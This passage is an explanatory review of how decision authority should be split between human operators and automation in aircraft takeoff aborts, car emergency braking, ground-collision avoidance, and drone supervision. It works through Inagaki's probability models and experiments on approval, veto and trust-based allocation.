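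When it is too late for either the computer or the pilot to stop, the computer always continues. This loses 10 units if the engine has failed, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The pilot should also continue but may not realise it is too late, because the warning appeared before V1. Suppose a pilot who believes the warning tries to stop one time in ten.

| Pilot's response when it is too late to stop | Probability | Cost | Expected loss |
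|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to stop | 0.086 | 100 | 8.6 |
| Continues with a failed engine | 0.724 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Continues with a working engine | 0.190 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 15.8 |

The computer should therefore decide, and the pilot's extra loss comes entirely from the few attempts to stop. The result does not depend much on how reliable the warning is. If only 20% of warnings were correct, the computer's expected loss would be 2 and the pilot's about 7.7. Continuing is the right choice whether or not the engine has failed, so the computer doesn't need a correct diagnosis in this last moment.

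Between these extremes, the computer can still stop in time but the pilot can't. The computer's expected loss depends on how much loss is assigned to braking hard at high speed, which can burst tyres or set the brakes on fire. If each such stop counts as a loss of 5 units, the computer's expected loss is lower than the pilot's 15.8, but if it counts as 20, the pilot's is lower. Inagaki therefore found no fixed answer for these cases.

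He also found that near V1, when at least the computer can still stop the plane, a pilot who can't tell whether the warning is correct does better to distrust it and continue the takeoff, because hesitating takes time and stopping becomes more dangerous with every second.

In the last phase, the computer would use its authority only to continue the takeoff, even if the pilot was trying to stop. Inagaki ruled out the reverse, arguing that no pilot would accept a computer that stopped the aircraft while they were trying to take off.

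The model's main weakness is its treatment of faults other than engine failure. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, and an aircraft with damaged controls may be unable to fly. Continuing the takeoff would then be disastrous, and stopping late might be less harmful. AIN reports that only 21% of the 97 serious accidents involved an engine failure. A computer that followed Inagaki's rule perfectly would not have helped in most of the others, and would have been dangerous if it had mistaken one of them for an engine failure.

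### Would a better display be enough?

The pilot's disadvantage in the last phase comes from misunderstanding the situation, so a designer might correct the misunderstanding and leave the pilot in charge. The pilot has to interpret a conventional "Engine failure" message, which means "stop" below V1 and "continue" above it. Inagaki proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In the model, a pilot who follows a "Go" message does exactly as well as the computer when it is too late to stop. With the numbers above, the pilot no longer tries to stop, and the expected loss falls from 15.8 to 8.

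In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found that a "Go" or "Abort" message was more effective than an "Engine failure" caution. They also pointed out that good advice can go out of date before the pilot acts on it, a problem they called time-fragility.

Suppose V1 is 140 knots, the aircraft gains four knots every second, and "Abort" appears at 137 knots. The message is correct for three quarters of a second. A pilot who takes a second and a half to respond begins braking at 143 knots, when the instruction is already wrong. A pilot who sees the message change to "Go" while responding may lose trust in it, although both messages were correct when they appeared. Inagaki, Takae and Moray proposed a display that would show how long the advice remained valid, but reading it would take some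 of the little time available.

The computer could allow for the pilot's delay by displaying "Go" as soon as there is too little time for a person to stop the aircraft. This would prevent late stops, but sometimes the aircraft would take off with a failed engine when a computer could have stopped it. The pilot would also have authority mostly in name. In practice the computer would make the decision, because a pilot with a second to obey a one-word instruction cannot review the reasons for it.

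Inagaki reports that in experiments with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could pass between the person and the automation. This supports the model, in which a display can remove the pilot's misunderstanding but not the delay. The experiments measured the accuracy of decisions about a fault the designers had anticipated, so they could not show how often a pilot's authority would save an aircraft from one that nobody had anticipated.

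The best level can also depend on what the designer wants to improve. Inagaki describes a simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki of an emergency procedure for a nuclear reactor with a ruptured steam generator tube. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7 under various assumptions about operator and automation reliability. Level 6, at which the operator has limited time to veto an action, gave the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the operator, gave the best result for workload. A rule requiring a person to approve every action would exclude both levels.

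### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

Car designers face a similar choice when a car ahead brakes sharply and the driver doesn't respond. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared the two with a simple probability model:

chance that a warning prevents the accident = chance of detecting the danger × chance of detecting that the driver isn't braking × chance that the driver responds in time

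chance that automatic braking prevents it = chance of detecting the danger × chance of detecting that the driver isn't braking

If the computer detects 95% of dangers and 99% of failures to brake, automatic braking prevents 94% of the accidents. If 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time, the warning prevents 66%. Automatic braking can't do worse on this measure, because the warning also depends on the driver responding in time.

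False alarms are the main argument against letting the computer brake. A system that only warns the driver has just as many, but a needless warning is annoying, while needless hard braking may cause the car behind to crash into the one that brakes. Because real danger is rare, most alarms may be false, as with the classifiers of pilots' workload. Suppose the computer checks the road 10,000 times while the driver isn't braking, and there is real danger only once. If it mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one once in 1,000 checks, it will brake needlessly about ten times for each real danger.

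In those 10,000 checks, automatic braking prevents 0.28 more accidents than warnings do (0.94 − 0.66), but it also replaces about ten needless warnings with ten needless stops. Automatic braking is therefore worth having only if the extra harm from a needless stop, compared with a needless warning, is less than about a thirty-fifth of the harm from an accident. If the sensor made a tenth as many false alarms, that limit would rise to a little over a quarter of the harm from an accident.

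A computer can make fewer false alarms by waiting for more data. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting makes a warning less useful, because the driver has less time to respond. Waiting reduces the benefit of automatic braking less, because no person has to react. The case for automatic action over a warning is therefore stronger when there is less time.

False alarms also change how people respond to correct ones. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and slowed their braking. In the model, this would lower the chance that a driver responds in time, so a system with many false alarms would prevent fewer accidents even when it correctly detected the danger.

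Missed alarms cause a different problem. *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh, 2005) reports finding it in an experiment with 20 students in a driving simulator. The car's cruise control followed the vehicle ahead in slow traffic but could brake only gently. When the vehicle ahead braked hard, an alert told the student to take over. After seven trials with correct alerts, the system failed to give one.

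| Situation | Average time to brake (seconds) |
|---|---|
| No alert system yet | 1.62 |
| After repeated correct alerts | 1.29 |
| First missed alert | 2.63 |

Students braked a third of a second sooner with a working alert than with no alert system, and a full second later when the alert failed. At 36 kilometres an hour, a car travels ten metres in that second. Half the students had another missed alert in the next trial, and they braked after 1.73 seconds, so the first failure had made them more careful.

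Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh doubted that this care would last, because the students' trust ratings recovered quickly once the alerts worked again. They concluded that cars need a technical backup. But the students' comments suggest a more lasting change. Before the missed alert, 15 of 27 comments showed reliance on the alerts, and six of 28 did afterwards. Another missed alert several trials later would have shown whether the students were still watching the road as carefully as they said.

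They considered three ways of handling the emergency:

| Scheme | What the system does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | Tells the driver to brake | 4 |
| Alert, then brake | Brakes if the driver has not responded after two seconds | 6 |
| Alert and brake together | Brakes immediately and tells the driver at the same time | 6.5 |

Inagaki, Itoh and Moray added level 6.5 to Sheridan's scale in 1997 for emergencies in which even a short veto period would be too long. When a car brakes automatically at level 7, the driver learns of it only afterwards and may be startled. Level 6.5 is meant to be as quick as level 7 but less surprising.

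In these schemes, the driver can brake harder than the automation, at 0.5 *g* compared with 0.4 *g*. But if the automation braked immediately at 36 kilometres an hour, a driver would have to react within about a quarter of a second to stop in a shorter distance. None of the average reaction times in the experiment was close to that.

The computer may also have to stop a driver from doing something, such as moving into the path of a faster car. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish hard protection, in which the system ignores the driver's steering for a while, from soft protection, in which the wheel becomes stiffer but a driver who pushes harder can still turn it. Soft protection lets the driver override the system when the sensor is wrong, but it also lets a mistaken driver who pushes hard enough make the dangerous move.

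### Systems that act when the pilot does not

Automatic ground-collision avoidance, the combat aircraft system that Inagaki placed at level 6, gives the clearest evidence from real emergencies. The 1999 design he described takes over if the pilot doesn't respond to a warning to pull up. The US Air Force began using such a system on its F-16s in 2014 and has since credited it with saving several pilots. In 2016, for example, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

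A warning could not have saved that student. In Inagaki and Sheridan's formula, the chance that an unconscious pilot responds is zero, so only automatic action can prevent the crash. A strict rule of human authority would have had no benefit, because nobody in the cockpit could exercise that authority. A count of pilots saved leaves out needless or harmful interventions. Still, avoiding the ground is unusually well suited to automation, because the ground doesn't move, the computer can carry a map of it, and pilots almost never intend to hit it.

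Inagaki and Parasuraman found that pilots face a harder decision when they doubt a warning about another aircraft than when they doubt one about the ground. A needless climb away from the ground usually wastes only time and fuel, but one away from another aircraft may lead into the path of a third. Inagaki reports that the best response depends on the reliability of the warning system, the chance of meeting other traffic and the consequences of a wrong or late action. A computer with authority to act would need good estimates of all three.

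The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a computer acts on a faulty sensor. Two of these airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor falsely indicated that it was too high. The pilots tried to counter the software but could not regain control. A simple probability of false alarms doesn't describe this danger well, because a broken sensor can keep producing the same false reading. The automation also created the time pressure, since neither aircraft had been in the danger that MCAS was designed to prevent.

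Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* reports Pritchett's objection that people can't delegate responsibility for a safe outcome, even when the automation is free to act on its own. They then have to watch it for subtle problems and take over instantly, often in situations they have rarely practised. Pritchett cites the 1951 report by Fitts and colleagues for the view that people are poor monitors, and complains that most automation can't detect when it is reaching its limits and alert them.

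Inagaki and Sheridan also link authority to responsibility but draw a different conclusion. They consider it unwise to hold the operator responsible for an accident merely because the operator had all the authority, if no person could have acted in time. On this view, if the computer has authority for the last two seconds, the operator should not be blamed for what happens in them. Responsibility would then pass to the people who had months to choose the sensors, set the threshold for action and decide how many false alarms were acceptable.

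## Sharing the choice between operator and system

Outside an emergency, the operator and the system can share the choice of automation level. The system can propose a change and wait for approval, or it can make the change unless the operator vetoes it. The operator can also set limits beforehand and let the system change the level within them. With both Vogl's coloured switches and Montgomery's tones, the level changed only after the operator approved it.

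Approval and veto work like management by consent and management by exception, but the proposal concerns who will do a task. A designer has to decide how much say the operator gets over the automation's actions and over changes in who does each task. For example, a drone may need approval for every new route, while the system can take over handling the pictures without approval.

### One busy minute under three arrangements

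Suppose the operator with four drones classifies all the pictures by hand, and three requests arrive at once: a new route, a picture of a possible truck and a fuel problem. The operator starts on the route, which takes 30 seconds. After 10 seconds, the system detects the overload and is ready to switch picture classification to software.

If the system needs approval, it displays its proposal, and nothing changes until the operator finishes the route and looks up. The proposal gives the operator a fourth request to answer, but answering takes only a button press because the system has already detected the overload and picked a task to automate. The automation starts 20 seconds late, or not at all if the operator goes straight from the route to the fuel problem.

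If the operator has 10 seconds to veto the change, the software takes over after 20 seconds, while the operator is still working on the route. The help comes sooner, but the operator may not know about it. They may look for the truck picture and find that the software has already dealt with it.

With limits set before the flight, the operator might have allowed the software to take over the pictures whenever three requests were waiting, except for pictures of vehicles. The software would then have taken over the other pictures after ten seconds and left the truck for the operator. This requires no attention during the busy minute, but it works only if the operator foresaw the situation. If they had set the limit at four requests, the software would not have taken over any pictures.

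| Arrangement | When the software takes over | If the operator does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | After 30 seconds or more | The operator keeps all the pictures |
| Veto | After 20 seconds | The software takes all the pictures |
| Limits set in advance | After 10 seconds | The software takes all the pictures except those of vehicles |

An arrangement that works when the system takes over a task may not work when the system hands it back. If the system returns the pictures unless the operator objects, an operator who misses the message doesn't know that the pictures are theirs again, and nobody classifies them. Asking for approval is safer because the software keeps classifying until the operator answers. The request also reminds the operator that the level of automation is still high.

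When the operator doesn't answer in time, approval loses the changes that were needed, and a veto lets through those that weren't. A veto is therefore the better choice when:

share of proposals that are right × cost of missing a needed change > share that are wrong × cost of a needless change

A designer with a poor trigger has good reason to ask for the operator's approval instead of offering a veto. In the earlier example of a brain-activity classifier that was right 83% of the time, only about 35% of the alarms were correct. A veto would then be better only if missing a needed change did more than about 1.9 times as much harm as making a needless one (0.65 ÷ 0.35). If 80% of the proposals were right, a veto would be better as long as a missed change did more than a quarter as much harm as a needless one.

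### Suggested and imposed automation in air traffic control

Clamann's *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (North Carolina State University, 2003) compared automation that the computer suggested with automation that it imposed. Forty novices did a simulated air traffic control task while monitoring a gauge. How well they monitored the gauge indicated their workload and determined when the computer would change who did part of the traffic task.

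The computer could automate one of four stages of that task: gathering information, analysing it, making decisions, or carrying out actions. Each person had automation for only one stage, except those in a control group, who had none. Everyone did two trials, one in which the computer suggested each change and the person could accept it, and one in which the computer made the change without asking.

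In Clamann's study, people did significantly better on the traffic task during automated periods when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it, and there was no evidence that this depended on the stage. Clamann had expected imposed changes to suit analysis and decision making, because answering suggestions would interrupt demanding thought, and suggestions to suit the other two stages. People also did better with automated information gathering than with automated decision making.

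The experiment was too small to rule out the pattern that Clamann expected. If the five groups were equal, each had eight people, and a comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. The benefit of suggestions is also hard to interpret because it applies to automated periods. People could turn down a suggestion that came at a bad moment, so the automated periods would tend to be those in which automation helped. Screening out badly timed automation may be the benefit of approval, but only scores for the whole session would show whether the refusals did any harm.

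Automated decision support also caused problems in a later air traffic control experiment. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* reports that more adaptive support made participants more frustrated and less willing to accept it, without improving their workload ratings. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of inferring a person's intentions. A controller may already have a plan for handling two converging aircraft, and because the computer cannot detect that plan, its solution gets in the way. Highlighting the two aircraft would fit almost any plan. The paper recommends roughly this kind of support, which brings information together and leaves every decision to the controller.

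### How often the system should ask

The work that approval adds for the operator depends on how often the system requests it. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports an MIT study of how often an automated planner should prompt an operator to consider a new plan. The plans changed what the vehicles did, not the level of automation, but a request to approve either kind of change interrupts the operator in the same way.

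Thirty-one people each supervised the same four vehicles used in the later MIT experiment on adjustable planners. The planner could produce a new plan about every ten seconds, but the researchers held plans back so that prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. At each prompt, a button turned green and a sound played. The operator could then open a screen comparing the new plan with the current one. Each person completed a ten-minute session at each rate.

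If considering a plan takes ten seconds, prompts every 30 seconds take a third of the session, while prompts every 120 seconds take only 8%. As expected, rapid replanning in the experiment could cause high workload, and the vehicles then did worse overall.

However, Cummings, How and colleagues report in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that only nine of the 31 operators consistently looked at new plans when prompted. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time, and performed significantly worse. Some operators ignored the prompts and replanned in quick succession on their own, which increased their workload and harmed the mission.

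This doesn't prove that following the prompts improved performance. The nine had more video game experience than average, and none had served in the military. Participants who had served tended to have negative attitudes to unmanned vehicles. Skill at games could have made the nine both more willing to work with the planner and better at the mission. To test whether following the prompts improves performance, researchers would have to randomly assign people to follow them or to choose their own times.

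Some operators also had reasons to ignore the planner. In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) reports that the planner frustrated about 35% of the participants, and some complained that its priorities differed from theirs. An operator who expects every proposal to pursue the wrong goal saves time by not opening it. The complaint about priorities led to the experiment in which operators could choose the planner's objectives.

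The nine operators who followed the prompts changed about 30% of the planner's plans. Cummings and colleagues compared them with an operator told to accept every plan at once and never add a search. The nine covered up to 30% more ground and found up to 50% more targets. They did no better at tracking targets or destroying hostile ones, which the planner already handled well. With prompts every 120 seconds, their advantage in ground covered disappeared, but they still found over 20% more targets.

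Approval can therefore help a good deal when the operator uses it to correct the planner. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the comparison used only the best performers. Part of the benefit may also come from the searches these operators added, which they could have done without reviewing any plans.

Even these nine found fewer targets and covered less ground when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120 seconds, although overall tests across the three rates showed no significant effect. They were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which performance tends to drop, and their workload did not differ significantly between rates. How much frequent prompts hurt performance thus seems to depend on how people respond to them.

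### Letting operators set the rate

If people differ this much, they might do better by choosing how often the system prompts them. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) added a dial to the same simulator that let 29 people set the time between prompts from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. The dial is a modest way to set limits in advance, because it controls when the system may interrupt but not what it may do. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, with prompts initially set to every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

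| Starting interval | People who never changed it | Median of the average intervals people used |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds |

Many people kept the interval they were given, and others stayed fairly close to it. The starting value a designer chooses therefore has a large influence even when people can change it. This probably matters for any limits an operator sets before a mission, because someone who has not yet been overloaded has little basis for changing them.

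Workload no longer differed significantly between the three starting rates, and Clare, Maere and Cummings conclude that the dial let people regulate it. But the dial did not improve performance overall, and people still found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when they started with prompts every 30 seconds.

People opened the planning screen about equally often whatever the starting rate, so extra replanning doesn't easily explain the poor results at 30 seconds. The prompts may have distracted even people who ignored them. Each session also used a different scenario. If the same scenario always went with the same starting rate, a slightly harder scenario could have produced the difference.

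### Allocating tasks by trust

A system could ask less often if it could predict which changes the operator would accept, and the operator's trust is an obvious basis for that prediction. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, go further and propose using trust to decide who does each task in a team of people and machines. Each team member moves up or down the "ladder" as its teammates' trust in it changes during the mission.

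They divide trust into three parts, which go beyond an operator's belief that automation will do its job:

- Capability is whether a team member can do the task now, which includes being in the right place and not being busy.
- Predictability is how likely the member is to succeed.
- Integrity is whether the member keeps to the mission's priorities and its legal and ethical limits, even when its own goals conflict with the team's.

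The proposal works roughly as follows:

1. The designers define the mission's purpose, its priorities and the tasks it requires.
2. They decide which team members can do each task.
3. They score each member on each task. A member scores 3 if it can do the task without help, 2 if it can do it but not with complete reliability, 1 if it needs support, and 0 if it cannot do it.
4. During the mission, team members exchange information and adjust their trust in one another as the situation and results change.
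5. The task goes to the most suitable member, unless its teammates trust it too little. It then goes to the next most suitable member, provided that this member would also stay within the legal and ethical limits.
6. The allocation serves as a kind of contract between the member doing the task and those it affects, who can negotiate it.

Baber and colleagues illustrate the scores with four software agents that must find their way out of a maze. Some squares hold tokens that one agent can collect but that trap other agents.

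| Task | Leader | Collector | Gate-user | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through the maze | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Help teammates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gather tokens | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Communicate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

The totals show how flexible each agent is, but they are not enough to decide which agent should do a particular task. The collector and the neutral agent both total 9, but only the collector can gather tokens. An allocation rule needs the scores for each task, a formula for combining them with trust, and a threshold below which trust is too low. Baber and colleagues specify neither the formula nor the threshold.

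The rule can increase errors when the operator trusts the wrong program. Suppose program A classifies 90% of pictures correctly and program B 80%, but the operator has just seen A make an obvious mistake and now trusts B more. If the rule gives the next 40 pictures to B, the operator can expect eight errors instead of four. This may still be worthwhile if the operator would otherwise spend four minutes rechecking all of A's answers, at six seconds each. Otherwise, the rule only adds errors. A also cannot regain the operator's trust while it gets no work.

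The proposal also assumes that designers can define the mission's priorities well in advance, that the scores are accurate, and that team members can understand one another's messages. The last assumption is hard to meet even in the maze, where a red square is a token to one agent and a trap to another. So far, the evidence is a computer simulation of the four agents, in which the combined trust score rose and fell during the mission. The simulation involved no people and did not compare the proposal with a rule that ignored trust.

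An adaptive system can also use an estimate of trust to decide what to show the operator. *An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces* (Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) describes a design for controlling a swarm of 30 or more drones. The design first makes the operator's workload manageable by automating more, postponing less urgent tasks or grouping similar ones. It then adds information to improve situation awareness, and finally explains the automation's reliability and reasoning so that the operator's trust matches what the automation can do.

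Workload comes first because an overloaded operator cannot absorb more information. In the example with programs A and B, the system would take over the pictures during the busy minute and display A's recent accuracy afterwards. But this order could fail if the operator distrusts A enough to recheck all its work. More automation would then save them little time until they had seen A's accuracy, which the design shows only after the busy minute.

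Both approaches need a current estimate of trust. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) tested a trust rating that people could update at any moment. Twenty-eight people used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. The system recommended flight paths, whose quality switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. People behaved more trustingly towards the recommendations when they reported high trust, so the rating contained some useful information about reliance. The rating did not change the automation, though, and a busy operator may not update it when the system needs a new one.

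### Drone stations that recommend actions

Recent designs for drone stations mostly require approval for actions, not for changes in the level of automation. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes one that NASA tested for mapping wildfires. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones, with and without an automated assistant. In one type of scenario, a drone's battery drained unusually fast. In the other, changing weather reduced visibility for all four drones.

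The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message whenever the score changed. At 50, it recommended a play, such as sending a drone back to base, and selected it on the screen. The pilot could ask why, change the play, choose another or do nothing. Without the assistant, pilots had the same plays but had to notice the problem and choose one themselves.

| Measure | Without assistant | With assistant |
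|---|---|---|
| Workload score | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| Situation awareness rating (maximum 46) | 27.4 | 27.3 |
| Trust rating (maximum 5) | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Pilots who acted on the battery problem | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the weather problem | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant differences in performance, workload, situation awareness or trust, but the last two rows suggest a large benefit from the assistant. Every pilot flew both with and without it. Eight acted on the battery problem only when they had the assistant, and none acted on it only when they didn't. If the assistant made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. For the weather problem, the figure is about 6%.

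The ratings may not reflect this benefit because people cannot report a problem they haven't noticed. A pilot who overlooks a failing battery has less to do and may feel well informed. Workload was also low throughout, so the assistant could not have reduced it much.

It is less clear which part of the assistant helped. A simple alarm might have been enough to make NASA's pilots act, since unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in the earlier MIT experiment with four aircraft. Nine of the ten pilots followed the recommended plays in both scenarios, and the tenth acted before a recommendation came. The researchers had scripted the advice to suit each problem, so the experiment could not show whether pilots would reject bad advice. Dulchinos and colleagues suggest that a station could automate more steps of a play as the operator's trust grows, but their experiment did not test this.

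*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a display designed for a future fighter cockpit. The pilot uses it to choose between whole plans for several drones. If a new missile site endangers a planned attack on an airfield, for example, the planner proposes two alternatives. The display compares them with the current plan by expected success, how well they meet the mission's objectives, and risk. The pilot may have to choose between a plan that is more likely to destroy the targets and one that is more likely to bring the drones back.

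The pilot spends time judging priorities and leaves the detailed scheduling to the planner. Coloured icons are meant to help the pilot spot problems quickly, and further details appear only on request. Ernst and colleagues developed the display with fighter pilots but have yet to evaluate it with them. A useful test would include plans whose predicted chance of success is wrong, because a pilot with only a few seconds to choose may have to rely on the two percentages alone.
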